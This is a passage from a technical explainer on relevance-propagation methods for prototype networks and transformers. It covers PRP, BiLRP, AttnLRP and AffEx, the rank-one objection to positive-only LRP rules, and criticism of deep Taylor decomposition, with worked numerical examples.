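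A dot product is easier to divide than a distance-based similarity because it is already a sum with one term per channel:

z · p = Σ_c z_c p_c

In the running example, with p = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and z = (0.8, 0.1, 0.2), the channel products are 0.72, 0.01 and 0.10. They add up to the full score of 0.83, so each product can serve as its channel's relevance.

| Channel | Prototype | Patch | Product | Share of the dot product | Share under the distance rule | Share under PRP |
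|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 87% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 12% | 90% | 0.1% |

Most of the relevance now goes to the channel that is strongly active in both vectors. Channels that are zero in both, which can dominate PRP's shares, receive none. The drawback is that the explanation no longer shows agreement about an absent feature, such as a missing wing bar. A feature that the prototype has and the patch lacks also receives zero relevance.

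A perfect match, where z equals p, causes no difficulty. The products are then the squares of the prototype's channels, and the shares are 76%, 1% and 23%, whereas PRP would give each channel a third.

These products are all positive because the features are all positive. Vision transformers usually produce both positive and negative features, so multiplying two negative values contributes positive relevance, and multiplying values of opposite sign contributes negative relevance.

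### What normalisation adds

A dot product grows with the size of the features as well as with their agreement. The patch (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of 1.5 with p, while p has only 1.07 with itself. Soria and colleagues call this dependence on length a drawback and restrict their analysis to vectors of length 1. Cosine similarity removes it by dividing by both lengths:

cos(z, p) = Σ_c z_c p_c / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

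In the example, the lengths are 0.831 and 1.034, and the cosine is 0.966. Dividing every channel's product by the same number gives 0.838, 0.012 and 0.116, so the percentages stay the same.

This division treats the patch's length as a constant, although every channel contributes to it. Multiplying the cosine's true gradient by the patch gives −0.058, −0.002 and 0.060, which sum to zero because stretching a patch doesn't change its cosine. Holding the length constant restores conservation but leaves out how each channel affects the cosine through the length.

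That effect can be large. Suppose the vectors have a fourth channel, with a value of 0.6 in the patch and 0 in the prototype. The cosine falls from 0.966 to 0.783, yet the fourth channel receives no relevance because its product is zero. A map built from the products would show a weaker match but not its cause, which recomputing the cosine without the channel would reveal.

When two vectors are normalised to length 1, their squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so both measures rank patches identically. However, applying the distance rule to p and z after scaling them to length 1 gives shares of 13%, 1% and 86%, almost the reverse of the cosine's. The same comparison can therefore produce opposite maps, depending on whether the user wants to explain the similarity or the remaining distance.

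### Fixed prototypes

After training, a prototype is usually a fixed vector, so the layer that computes z · p is an ordinary weighted sum with the prototype's channels as weights and no bias. LRP's basic rule then yields exactly the channel products. Setting one channel of the patch to zero lowers the dot product by that channel's product, so LRP matches the leave-one-out score, which measures how far the output falls when one feature is missing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that this agreement holds for linear networks in general. It does not hold for the cosine, which falls by 0.49 instead of 0.84 when the first channel is removed, because the patch also becomes shorter.

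Contrastive explanations are simpler with dot products too. The rival prototype q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) has a dot product of 0.19 with z, which is 0.64 less than p's, and the whole difference comes from the first channel. The difference has no bias term, so no midpoint is needed. If p and q match different patches, the difference is still a sum of products, whereas the Euclidean comparison is no longer linear.

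With cosine similarity, the score for p exceeds the score for q by 0.526, and the channels receive relevances of 0.653, −0.012 and −0.115. The third channel's relevance is negative even though p and q have the same value there, because q is shorter and dividing by its length gives that channel a larger weight.

If a network feeds its dot products directly into the final linear layer, the basic rule can propagate a class score back to the latent patches at the positions max pooling selected. Some networks first apply an activation function to each similarity. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the standard LRP treatment, which passes the relevance through such a function unchanged.

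Soria and colleagues explain cosine-based networks in a different way, without dividing the score at all. Their abductive latent explanations are sets of reported similarities that are sufficient to guarantee the predicted class. The method relies on a version of the triangle inequality for angles:

cos(z, q) ≤ cos(z, p) cos(p, q) + √(1 − cos²(z, p)) √(1 − cos²(p, q))

Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a lower limit. In the example, the cosine between p and q is 0.651. A user who knows only that z has a cosine of 0.966 with p can conclude that its cosine with q lies between 0.433 and 0.825 (the true value is 0.440). Because the upper limit is below 0.966, z must be more similar to p than to q, and the user doesn't need q's score to know this. An algorithm adds patch–prototype pairs until limits of this kind rule out every other class. The guarantee applies to the latent patches but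 does not show which pixels produced them.

### Pairs of features and BiLRP

A prototype can also be treated as the backbone's output for a training photograph. The similarity then depends on two images, and a single map of the new photograph cannot show which of its parts matched which parts of the training photograph. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image.

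The reason for using pairs is clearest in a linear model. If a matrix W turns images x and x′ into feature vectors, their dot product is

y = Σ_i Σ_i′ (W_i · W_i′) x_i x′_i′

where W_i is the column of W for pixel i. Every term contains one pixel from each image.

For deeper networks, Eberle and colleagues use a second-order version of deep Taylor decomposition. At their root point the constant and first-order terms vanish, which leaves only terms for pairs. The resulting rule sends relevance from a pair of neurons (k, k′) to pairs (j, j′) in the layer below:

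R_jj′ = Σ_kk′ [a_j a_j′ ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j′k′) / Σ_jj′ a_j a_j′ ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j′k′)] R_kk′

Here ρ(w) equals w for negative weights and (1 + γ)w for positive ones, so a larger γ favours positive contributions. Setting γ to zero gives a second-order version of the basic rule. For networks without biases, the relevance of all pairs adds up to the similarity.

Applying this rule directly would require a table with one entry for every pair of neurons in a layer. Eberle and colleagues prove that ordinary LRP gives the same result:

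BiLRP(y, x, x′) = Σ_m LRP(φ_m, x) ⊗ LRP(φ_m, x′)

The function φ_m is the m-th output feature, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other. Suppose two images have two pixels each, and LRP gives these maps:

| Feature | Map of the first image | Map of the second image | Contribution to the dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

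In the first image, the first pixel receives a relevance of 2 for its match with the second image's first pixel. The second pixel receives 1 for its match with the second image's first pixel and 2 for its match with the second image's second pixel. These relevances add up to the similarity of 5.

Adding up the pairs for each pixel in the first image gives a map of 2 and 3. LRP produces the same map if the second image's features serve as a fixed prototype. The ordinary LRP map is thus a summary of the BiLRP table, provided that relevance is conserved in the second image.

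With h output features, BiLRP needs 2h LRP passes. The last feature layer of VGG-16 has 8,192 outputs for a 128 × 128 image, so it would need 16,384 passes. Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by randomly projecting the features to 100 dimensions. The projection preserves dot products only approximately, so the maps explain a slightly different similarity. A part prototype would not need the projection, because only the channels at one position matter. With 128 channels, it would take 256 passes, and half of them could be stored and reused because the prototype's photograph never changes.

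The output is also large, since two 128 × 128 images have about 268 million pairs of pixels. Pooling the result into squares of 8 × 8 pixels, as Eberle and colleagues did, leaves 65,536 pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to learned representations, also groups pixels into patches and leaves out pairs with relevance near zero. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports a later application to text encoders and compares BiLRP with integrated Jacobians, which also multiplies two matrices but obtains them by averaging slopes over a series of interpolated inputs.

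The main test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer. Eberle and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce almost exactly the output of a hand-written program that counted the matches between two sequences of six digits. They then compared each method's 6 × 6 table of digit pairs with the true matches. Two simple baselines, one based on squared products of the inputs and the other on squared second derivatives, performed poorly. BiLRP with γ = 0 came much closer but also produced spurious negative relevance. Increasing γ to 0.09 removed much of this negative relevance and gave the best agreement.

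This test assumes that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation. LRP does not guarantee that, so a mismatch could mean that the network counted matches differently. The agreement is still good evidence that the method can recover pairs in a small network, although the task is far simpler than matching parts of photographs.

On photographs, BiLRP revealed matches that a user might not expect. VGG-16's similarity between a horse and a sheep came partly from the horse's muzzle and the sheep's head. In a video of a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity between frames came from a stationary corner flag, although the high similarity alone would have suggested that the network recognised the moving player.

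BiLRP does not transfer directly to ProtoPNet's distance, because the squared distance contains each vector's squared length as well as the dot product. The squared lengths pair features within the same image, so a complete explanation would need two more tables of feature pairs, one for each image.

### Products and softmax in attention layers

The attention layers of a transformer also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. They compute a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The dot products between queries and keys, divided by a constant, form a matrix of scores Z. A softmax turns each row of Z into attention weights that sum to 1. These weights form the matrix A, and each row of the output O = AV is a weighted sum of the values V.

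AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half of a product's relevance to each factor. As You and colleagues restate the rule, the contribution of attention weight A_ji and value V_ip to output O_jp leads to the same message for both:

(A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp)) R_jp

A factor's relevance is the sum of the messages from all the outputs it influences. The 2 in the denominator conserves relevance by preventing double counting. For a product ab, the slope with respect to a is b, so multiplying slope by input would assign the whole product to a, and likewise to b. Equal shares are also the Shapley values when both factors have a reference value of zero, because the product is zero if either factor is set to zero. The sizes of the factors don't affect the split, so 1000 and 0.006 receive 3 each, just as 2 and 3 do.

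If this rule were applied to the match between p and z, it would split the first channel's product of 0.72 into 0.36 for the patch and 0.36 for the prototype. Each photograph would receive 0.415 in total. Treating the prototype as fixed assigns all 0.83 to the new photograph, while BiLRP distributes it among pairs of features, one from each photograph.

For softmax, AttnLRP uses

R_Z,i = Z_i (R_A,i − A_i Σ_k R_A,k)

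This formula is the softmax function's gradient multiplied by its input, with each attention weight's relevance written as the weight times a constant. You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as locally conservative, but this formula alone does not conserve relevance. With scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive only 0.24 and 0. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but gives the scores relevances of 1.43 and −1.19. The same question of conservation arises in PIP-Net, which applies a softmax to its prototype scores.

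You et al. found another ambiguity in the rule for products. Equal splitting depends on how the factors are grouped, even though the product does not. For a product of 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different explanations.

One test compared two attention networks without softmax, trained on small images of handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied the matrices. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and neither network's maps correlated noticeably with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but these maps had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, so consistency alone does not make a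 map accurate.

An older method, CP-LRP, avoids both rules by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance to the values. On BERT, a language model, its relevance scores correlated with leave-one-out scores at 0.52 for short film reviews, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. For longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. In tests that removed many words, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant words slightly better in the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79), and CP-LRP did so in the long ones (6.75 against 6.36).

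These results do not settle which method is better. Leave-one-out assigns the full 24 to every factor of the product above, so it measures the effect of removing one factor at a time and does not divide the output among the factors. CP-LRP is simpler, but it cannot show why the network attended to one position instead of another.

### Support images as prototypes

In few-shot segmentation, a model receives a few support images in which a mask marks some object, then finds the same kind of object in a new image. The support images define the class. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) presents AffEx, a method for finding which support pixels led to the result without using gradients or relevance rules.

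AffEx starts with the similarities the model computes between every position in the new image and every support position. A softmax turns the similarities for each new-image position into weights over the support set. AffEx then divides each weight by the total that the support position receives from the whole new image. For example, if a support position receives a weight of 0.2 from one new-image position and 0.8 in total, its value for that new-image position is 0.25. The method averages these values over the segmented region and over the model's layers, and can use the mask to make background values negative. Because of the division, a support position with very little total weight can still rank highly if nearly all of that weight comes from the segmented region.

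De Marinis and colleagues tested the rankings by keeping only the top 1% or 5% of support pixels and replacing the rest with zeros. They measured the loss in mIoU, a score for the overlap between predicted and true regions. For DCAMA, a model that matches images by attention, keeping AffEx's top 1% lowered mIoU by 11.56 points on the Pascal dataset with five support images. With XRAI, the best gradient method, mIoU fell by 26.25 points.

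They also built a model with a prototype head. It averages the support features under the mask into a foreground prototype and compares each new position with it by cosine. This cosine divides exactly among the support positions s:

cos(q, P) = Σ_s m_s (q · v_s) / ‖Σ_s m_s v_s‖

Here q is the normalised feature at the new position, P the prototype, v_s a normalised support feature and m_s its mask value. Suppose the mask covers two support positions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and q is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between q and P is then 0.71, all of it from the first position. A conventional heatmap of each support feature's similarity to the prototype would give both positions the same value, 0.71, because it does not depend on q. AffEx uses the separate terms q · v_s, although after its softmax the final map no longer sums to the cosine.

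The table shows the prototype head's loss in mIoU (lower is better). LIME switches image regions on and off and fits a linear model to the results. The noisy mask is the support mask with a little random noise added, so it effectively selects object pixels at random.

| Ranking | Pascal, 1 support image, top 1% | Pascal, 5 support images, top 5% | COCO, 5 support images, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
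| AffEx | 21.84 | 17.25 | 18.40 |
| AffEx without the mask | 22.90 | 16.59 | 17.27 |
| Similarity to the prototype | 24.97 | 19.18 | 19.16 |
| LIME | 28.09 | 15.82 | 15.91 |
| Noisy mask | 39.72 | 19.83 | 18.99 |

Taking the new image into account improves slightly on plain similarity to the prototype. With five support images and the top 5% of pixels, LIME does better than both.

AffEx performed much worse on GF-SAM and Matcher. These models use matching only to place point prompts, and a separate decoder then segments whole objects. With the top 1% of pixels, the noisy mask, which selects random pixels from across the object, beat every method that ranks individual pixels in seven of eight settings. On GF-SAM with one Pascal support image, the noisy mask lost 11.41 points, while AffEx, which selects the model's strongest matches, lost 34.66. A fully random ranking lost 40.81.

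De Marinis and colleagues interpret this failure as evidence that the decoder determines the output. That interpretation could explain any poor result, so they tested it by weakening the strongest half of the similarities inside the mask. DCAMA lost 58% of its mIoU and INSID3, another matching model, lost 83%, compared with 31% for GF-SAM and 24% for Matcher. The evidence is less clear for Matcher, because it lost 28% when they weakened only the strongest quarter, close to DCAMA's 31%.

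Removing or restoring all the support pixels step by step did not rank the methods reliably either. Most of each curve was flat, and the fluctuations in each curve were as large as the differences between methods. AffEx ranked first by the gap between the two curves in five of eight comparisons, and the noisy mask ranked first in the other three.

Like upsampled heatmaps, AffEx also places each support position's value at the corresponding image location without accounting for the encoder's receptive field. De Marinis and colleagues suggest refining its maps with relevance propagation.

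## From the matched patch back to the pixels

PRP's channel rule distributes a prototype's similarity score over the channels of a single latent patch. To carry the score back through the backbone, Gautam and colleagues use existing rules for ordinary image classifiers. They apply one rule to the convolutions and another to the pixels, following a scheme that Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*.

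### The rules for convolutions and pixels

The αβ rule for convolutions separates the positive contributions to a neuron from the negative ones:

R_i = Σ_j (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) R_j

Here z_ij⁺ is input i's contribution to neuron j if that contribution is positive, and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ is the sum of z_ij⁺ over all inputs. z_ij⁻ and z_j⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. The rule conserves relevance if α + β = 1. Gautam and colleagues print z_i instead of z_j in the denominators, which appears to be a misprint, because a neuron's shares would then not add up to 1.

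PRP sets α to 1 and β to 0, which gives the positive-only rule from earlier sections. The neuron in the first section had contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 4, so its inputs receive 4 and 0. With α = 2 and β = −1 they would receive 8 and −4. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, but that α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

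Pixels need a different rule because zero has no special meaning for them. If black has the value 0, multiplying pixels by weights would make every black pixel irrelevant, even where the network responds to darkness. The z^B rule uses the smallest and largest possible values of each pixel, l_i and h_i:

R_i = Σ_j [(z_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (z_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻)] R_j

A pixel's share of the relevance depends on how far its value is above the minimum if its weight is positive, and on how far it is below the maximum if its weight is negative. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1 and a neuron has weights of 3 and −2. For pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2, the neuron outputs 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The rule's terms for the two pixels are 3 × (0.5 − 0) = 1.5 and −2 × (0.2 − 1) = 1.6. If the neuron's relevance is 1.1, dividing it in proportion to these terms gives the pixels 0.53 and 0.57. The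 positive-only rule would give the second pixel nothing, although its low value helped keep the output high. If preprocessing shifts or rescales the pixels, l and h have to be the minimum and maximum after that step.

Neither rule turns positive relevance negative, and a prototype's similarity score is always positive. A PRP map therefore cannot show that a pixel made the match worse.

The positive-only rule can also assign relevance to the wrong input when a channel is inactive. Suppose two inputs to the last convolution before ProtoPNet's sigmoid contribute 2 and −5 to one channel. They sum to −3, which the sigmoid maps to 0.05. If the prototype is also near zero in that channel, PRP's channel rule can give the channel a large share of the score. The positive-only rule then sends that entire share to the input that contributed 2, which pushed the channel away from the prototype's value,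 and none to the input that contributed −5, which kept the channel near zero.

PRP's channel rule has by then already broken deep Taylor decomposition's assumption that an almost inactive channel carries almost no relevance.

### Residual connections and batch normalisation

Gautam and colleagues used ResNet34 as the backbone in their experiments. It contains two operations that need some preparation before the αβ rule applies.

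A residual connection copies the input of a block of layers and adds it to the block's output. Addition is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1, so LRP can divide the relevance between the copy and the block. If the copy contributes 3 and the block contributes 1, a relevance of 4 is divided into 3 and 1. If the block contributes −1 instead, the sum is 2. The basic rule then divides a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1, while the positive-only rule divides it into 2 and 0. The block's share passes back through its convolutions and is added to the copy's share at the block's input.

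After training, batch normalisation rescales each channel with a fixed mean and standard deviation, so it can be merged into the convolution before it. Suppose the contributions to the convolution's output are 8 and −3, the stored mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2, and the learned scale and shift are 1 and 0.5. The normalised output is (5 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = 1.5. A single convolution with half the weights and a bias of −1 gives the same result, with contributions of 4 and −1.5.

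Merging can change the map. If the learned scale is −1, the merged contributions are −4 and 1.5, so the positive-only rule sends the relevance to the second input. Passing relevance through the normalisation unchanged and then applying the rule to the original convolution would send it to the first. The merged version is better because it uses each input's actual effect on the normalised output.

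### How one position can mark several regions

Suppose an image has six pixels in a row, and each of three hidden neurons takes a different pair of neighbouring pixels as input, with no overlap. Their activations are 3, 0 and 2, and a latent neuron adds them to get 5. If the latent neuron has a relevance of 5, the hidden neurons receive 3, 0 and 2. The first two pixels share 3, the last two share 2, and the middle two receive nothing.

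One position in the latent grid has produced two separate bright regions. An upsampled heatmap of that position alone would have a single peak at its centre, on the two pixels with no relevance. Interpolation uses only the latent value of 5, whereas relevance propagation also uses the activations 3, 0 and 2.

This is why the yellow square and the letters "ST" can appear together in Gautam and colleagues' stop-sign map. But we can't tell from this example whether the regions matter to a particular prototype, because any pixel that feeds an active neuron can receive relevance. The map for another prototype matched at the same position might have highlighted the same two regions.

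### The rank-one objection

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that maps from the positive-only rule depend very little on a network's upper layers. Their argument has four premises:

1. For a given image, the rule multiplies a layer's relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.
2. The whole backward pass is therefore a product of such matrices, applied to a starting vector of relevance.
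3. A long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.
4. Software rescales each map before displaying it, which removes the multiple.

If all four hold, the displayed map depends almost entirely on the image and the lower layers. Changing the starting vector, and so the output being explained, barely changes the map.

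A network with two neurons per layer illustrates the third premise. Suppose that in every layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The table compares what happens when all the relevance starts in the first neuron with what happens when it all starts in the second.

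| Layers passed | Start in the first neuron | Start in the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

The starting values are opposites, but after four layers the results differ by less than 0.01. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passed on 150% to the neuron directly below and −50% to the other, the results after four layers would be (8.5, −7.5) and (−7.5, 8.5). These results remain distinct, but each contains large values that nearly cancel. In deep networks, the basic rule's maps have a similar defect and look noisy.

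Sixt and colleagues prove the convergence for sequences of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, if the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Dense layers, which connect every input to every output, meet these conditions. A 1 × 1 convolution does not, because it never mixes positions, so the convergence happens separately at each position. Larger convolutions overlap and mix positions, but more slowly than dense layers.

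They tested how strong this effect is in practice on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with pairs of random vectors, propagated both vectors down, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. Every rule except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on at least one network. For the positive-only rule on the six-layer network, the median was above 0.999999. The setting α = 2, β = −1 also converged, so some negative entries are not enough to prevent convergence.

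The maps for different classes were correspondingly similar. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The maps also stayed nearly the same when Sixt and colleagues replaced the upper layers' weights with random numbers, even though this destroys the classifier.

One reply came from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which uses a benchmark with known answers, built from computer-generated scenes and questions about the objects in them. The positive-only rule did well at highlighting the objects each question was about. A later version of the paper suggested that convergence might be a problem only in very deep networks.

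Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and maps for a different question. The relevance moved to other objects in the maps for a different question, but the maps for a wrong answer looked the same as those for the correct answer.

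The question is an input to the network, so changing it changes the activations that the rule uses in the backward pass, whereas changing the answer changes only the starting vector. The benchmark result is therefore compatible with the objection, and it shows that a map can mark the right object without depending on the output it is supposed to explain.

### A different account of the same behaviour

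Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps are insensitive to random weights in the upper layers but explain it differently. A neuron is active when its weights point roughly in the direction of its input. Rules that keep only positive terms add up the weights of active neurons, so the result resembles the input, even when the upper layers have random weights. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough neurons, the map is approximately a rescaled copy of the image.

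To distinguish between the two accounts, they removed most of the upper weights instead of randomising them. In convolutions, for example, they kept only the first row and column of each kernel. The maps then lost much of their content, whereas they interpret the rank-one account as implying that no change to the upper layers should affect the maps. This evidence is not decisive, because the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes zero and orthogonal columns, and removing most of the weights makes both more likely.

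A second experiment resembles the situation in PRP. Zheng and colleagues started from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of the positive activations at each layer of VGG-16. The two starting sets gave clearly different maps in the lower layers, but in the upper layers the difference disappeared and both maps approached the ordinary one.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which input information the network used, not how much each pixel contributed to the output. If so, a PRP map would show which parts of the image produced the winning latent patch, but would reveal much less about which of those parts made the patch resemble the prototype.

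### What the objection implies for PRP

PRP borrows a scheme designed for classifiers that end in dense layers, and the scheme does not use the positive-only rule in those layers. ProtoPNet has no dense layers below its prototype layer, so PRP applies the positive-only rule to every convolution above the input. ResNet34 has 33 convolutions, and ProtoPNet adds two more.

Those two are 1 × 1 convolutions, so convergence happens only within each position. This can preserve differences between positions in an ordinary classifier, but PRP starts with all its relevance at one position. Two prototypes that match best at the same position could therefore get nearly the same map, even if their channels are very different.

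The starting vectors may already be close to each other. In the running example, the second channel of z matches both the prototype p and the rival q perfectly, so PRP gives that channel 98.9% of the relevance for p and 99.87% for q. These shares are almost the same even though p is much nearer to z.

The claim about PRP is an inference, because Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments before PRP existed and Zheng and colleagues studied ordinary classifiers. The effect could be weaker in ResNet34 than in the two-neuron example because residual connections pass part of the relevance down unmixed. If half the relevance took that route in every layer of the example, the two results would differ by 0.18 after four layers instead of 0.008. However, ResNet-50 also has residual connections, and its maps converged.

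The other feature is the 3 × 3 convolution, which lets different channels use different neighbouring positions. The maps for two prototypes could then be bright in different broad areas but have the same fine detail within each area.

Gautam and colleagues report that the maps of several prototypes together are better than a single LRP map for finding images with artefacts. This suggests that the maps are not all alike, but they would differ anyway because prototypes often match best at different positions.

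A direct test would need only a trained ProtoPNet. For each image, one would collect pairs of prototypes that win at the same position, compute their PRP maps, and measure the cosine similarity between the two maps in each pair. Random positive vectors already have a fairly high cosine similarity, so the comparison should also include maps that start from random positive channel vectors at that position, and the similarity of the starting vectors. If the maps for a beak prototype and a wing prototype are as similar as those from random vectors, the prototypes contribute almost nothing to the maps beyond their position. Repeating the test with other backbone rules would show whether the positive-only rule is responsible.

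### Composite and contrastive rules

The most common reply to the objection is to use different rules in different layers. The choices differ widely even for the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2:

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | −4 |
| αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Flat | 2 | 2 |

The γ rule favours positive contributions, as BiLRP does, and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The flat rule divides relevance equally regardless of contribution, which spreads it smoothly over a receptive field.

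A composite scheme uses different propagation rules for different layers. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the usual practice is to apply the basic rule, or a stabilised version called the ε rule, to the dense layers near the output, the αβ rule to the convolutional layers, and the flat or z^B rule at the pixels.

One test scores composites by dividing the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object by the fraction of the image that the box covers. If a box covers a quarter of the image and receives half of the positive relevance, the score is 2.

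| Rules | PASCAL VOC 2007, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat at the input | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| Positive-only throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Basic throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A composite with α = 1 improves on the positive-only rule by a large margin on PASCAL VOC but a small one on ImageNet. PASCAL VOC photographs often show several kinds of object, so a map that ignores the chosen class will spread relevance over the wrong objects. ImageNet labels only one class per photograph and rarely exposes this fault.

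The score assumes that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the class score more. That supports this assumption on average, but a network can still use the background in a particular image. Neither CaffeNet nor VGG-16 has residual connections, so the results are not direct evidence for PRP's backbone.

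Sixt and colleagues reply that a composite does not change the convergence in the convolutions. On VGG-16, the rules in the dense layers could brighten or darken coarse areas of the map but could not change the detail inside each area. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed map that the upper layers can rescale on a coarse grid, such as 8 × 8. On ResNet-50, even this coarse effect was weak. For PRP, only one cell of the grid has any relevance.

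A composite for PRP would therefore have to replace the positive-only rule within the backbone. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses such a scheme for ordinary classifiers, with the ε rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle layers and z^B near the input. In PRP, the ε rule could cover ProtoPNet's two added convolutions and perhaps the last blocks of the backbone. A long positive-only chain below them could still erase most of the difference. The γ rule keeps some negative relevance in every layer, but the convergence with α = 2 is a reason to measure its effect before relying on it.

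Contrastive relevance instead subtracts one relevance map from another. Sixt and colleagues discuss a version that scales the chosen class's map and the combined map of all other classes to the same total, then subtracts the second from the first. For prototypes, one could subtract the map of a rival prototype, starting both maps from the same patch.

Subtracting the maps removes what they share, but it cannot restore a difference that the backward pass has erased. In the two-neuron example, the difference after four layers is (0.008, −0.008), which would look as vivid as (0.8, −0.8) when rescaled for display. Sixt and colleagues therefore argue that contrastive LRP makes maps more sensitive to the class without solving the underlying problem.

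The same limit applies to the contrastive channel shares from the midpoint rule. For a given image, every backbone step is linear in the relevance, so propagating a difference gives the same map as propagating each term separately and subtracting the results. The midpoint rule gives a better starting vector for comparing p with q, but the positive-only rule can still lose what distinguishes them.

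### The choice of root point

Sixt and Landgraf also question the theory behind the rules. They argue that deep Taylor decomposition places too few limits on the choice of root point.

The neuron that computes 3a₁ − 2a₂ shows the problem. At the input (2, 1), its output is 4. The earlier derivation of the positive-only rule lowered the first input to reach the root (2/3, 1), which gave shares of 4 and 0. Raising the second input instead reaches the root (2, 3), where the output is also zero, and gives shares of 3 × (2 − 2) = 0 and −2 × (1 − 3) = 4. All the relevance then goes to the input that lowers the output. Other roots give 2 and 2, or any other pair that adds up to 4.

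Sixt and Landgraf prove two results about deep Taylor decomposition applied to a whole network. If each layer's root point stays constant for small changes in the layer's input, the relevance is the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. The method then reduces to a form of the gradient, which it was supposed to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, the result includes an extra term that depends on how they vary. The theory doesn't restrict this term, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any relevance map.

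They also checked whether the usual root points are valid. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. In a random network with three layers, every rule they tested placed some roots outside the input's region. Some roots even had the same output as the input, so the change from root to input could not explain the output.

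*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, the original proposal, gives a partial answer. It treats the root as a free choice and gives criteria for a good one. The root should remove the object that the network detected, and the nearest root is a natural candidate. For the neuron above, the nearest root is about (1.08, 1.62), with shares of 2.77 and 1.23. This criterion picks a single answer here, but it differs from the positive-only rule that PRP uses.

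Under later guidance, roots should also be possible inputs to the layer, such as non-negative activations. Both (2/3, 1) and (2, 3) satisfy this. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory and contrast it with Shapley values, which follow uniquely from a set of axioms.

Their criticism shows that deriving a rule from deep Taylor decomposition is weak evidence for that rule. The positive-only rule may still give correct maps, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

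### Recent work on convolutional and transformer backbones

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backward rules among the choices that papers often leave unstated, and links these rules to maps that fail to change when the network changes. It recommends reporting such choices before interpreting a map. For PRP, that means stating the rule for each group of layers, how residual connections and batch normalisation are handled, and the pixel bounds.

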